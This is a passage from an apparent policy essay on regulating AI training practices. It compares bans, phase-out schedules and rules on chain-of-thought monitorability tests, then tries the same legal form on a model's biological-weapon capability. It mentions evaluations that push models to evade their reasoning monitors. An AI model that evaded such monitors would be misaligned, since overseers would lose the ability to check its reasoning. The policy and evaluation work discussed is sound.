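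The schedule would be better than a sudden ban if many developers depend on process supervision, which scores each step of the reasoning. A sudden ban would make them retrain many products at once, and some might rush into poorly tested substitutes. Lawmakers won't know how many developers depend on process supervision until they see the records, which is another reason to collect the records first.

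A rule on monitoring results is better when monitorability falls for reasons unrelated to grading, such as the pretraining improvements and design changes that OpenAI studied. Such a rule could stop that decline, while the schedule and the ban would not. It would also permit a method like Bakker and Anwar's if it worked.

But a results rule has to specify how hard evaluators try to make the model evade the monitor. Redwood describes four levels: a simple request, a carefully chosen prompt, some fine-tuning, and heavy training. One participant in the forum discussion was interested in having companies commit to disclosing monitorability results, perhaps checked by a third party, rather than to reaching a set score. Evaluators could then use a wider range of tests, including ones too unreliable to decide whether a company may use its model. Disclosure would be a sensible requirement for the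 first year of the draft's monitoring test, before a failing score blocks a model.

### Trying the same form on a biological capability

Suppose lawmakers want to phase out a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two levels of this ability. At the first, a model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. At the second, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first level but not the second.

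| Part | Can a drafter fill it in? |
|---|---|
| Controlled quantity | No; the result is a judgement about levels, with no unit to count |
| Baseline | No; there is no measured amount to cut from |
| Control steps | No; "50% of baseline" has no clear meaning |
| Research exemption | Partly; vaccine researchers may need much the same ability |
| Smaller developers | Partly; governments could share tests, but developers may not be able to comply |
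| Records and inspection | Yes, for training data and test results |
| Accidents | No; the capability often arrives without anyone intending it |
| Penalties | Yes for unsafe release, but hard to justify for an ability nobody intended |
| Review | Partly; a panel can revise the tests, but there are no steps to bring forward |

A drafter might try to use the estimated risk as the missing quantity. thezvi relays Anthropic's rough figures for new biological weapons: a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given group tries to develop one, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. Multiplied together, these give

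0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005% at the low end, and

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2% at the high end.

The high figure is 400 times the low one, and thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low. A government couldn't tell whether a developer had halved a risk this uncertain.

Developers currently control access instead. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biological safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in biology can apply to use Mythos. A law could regulate who gets access and how well the safeguards work, but the capability would remain in the weights.

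The form works again if lawmakers limit a practice that contributes to the capability instead of the capability itself. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes that model's weakness at biological threat tasks partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. A drafter could therefore limit the share of reinforcement-learning compute spent on tasks that reward work with dangerous pathogens. Alder could reduce that share to zero, and inspectors could check it the same way they check graded reasoning. But a capable model might still work out the missing steps, so the government would have to keep testing it even after Alder complied fully.
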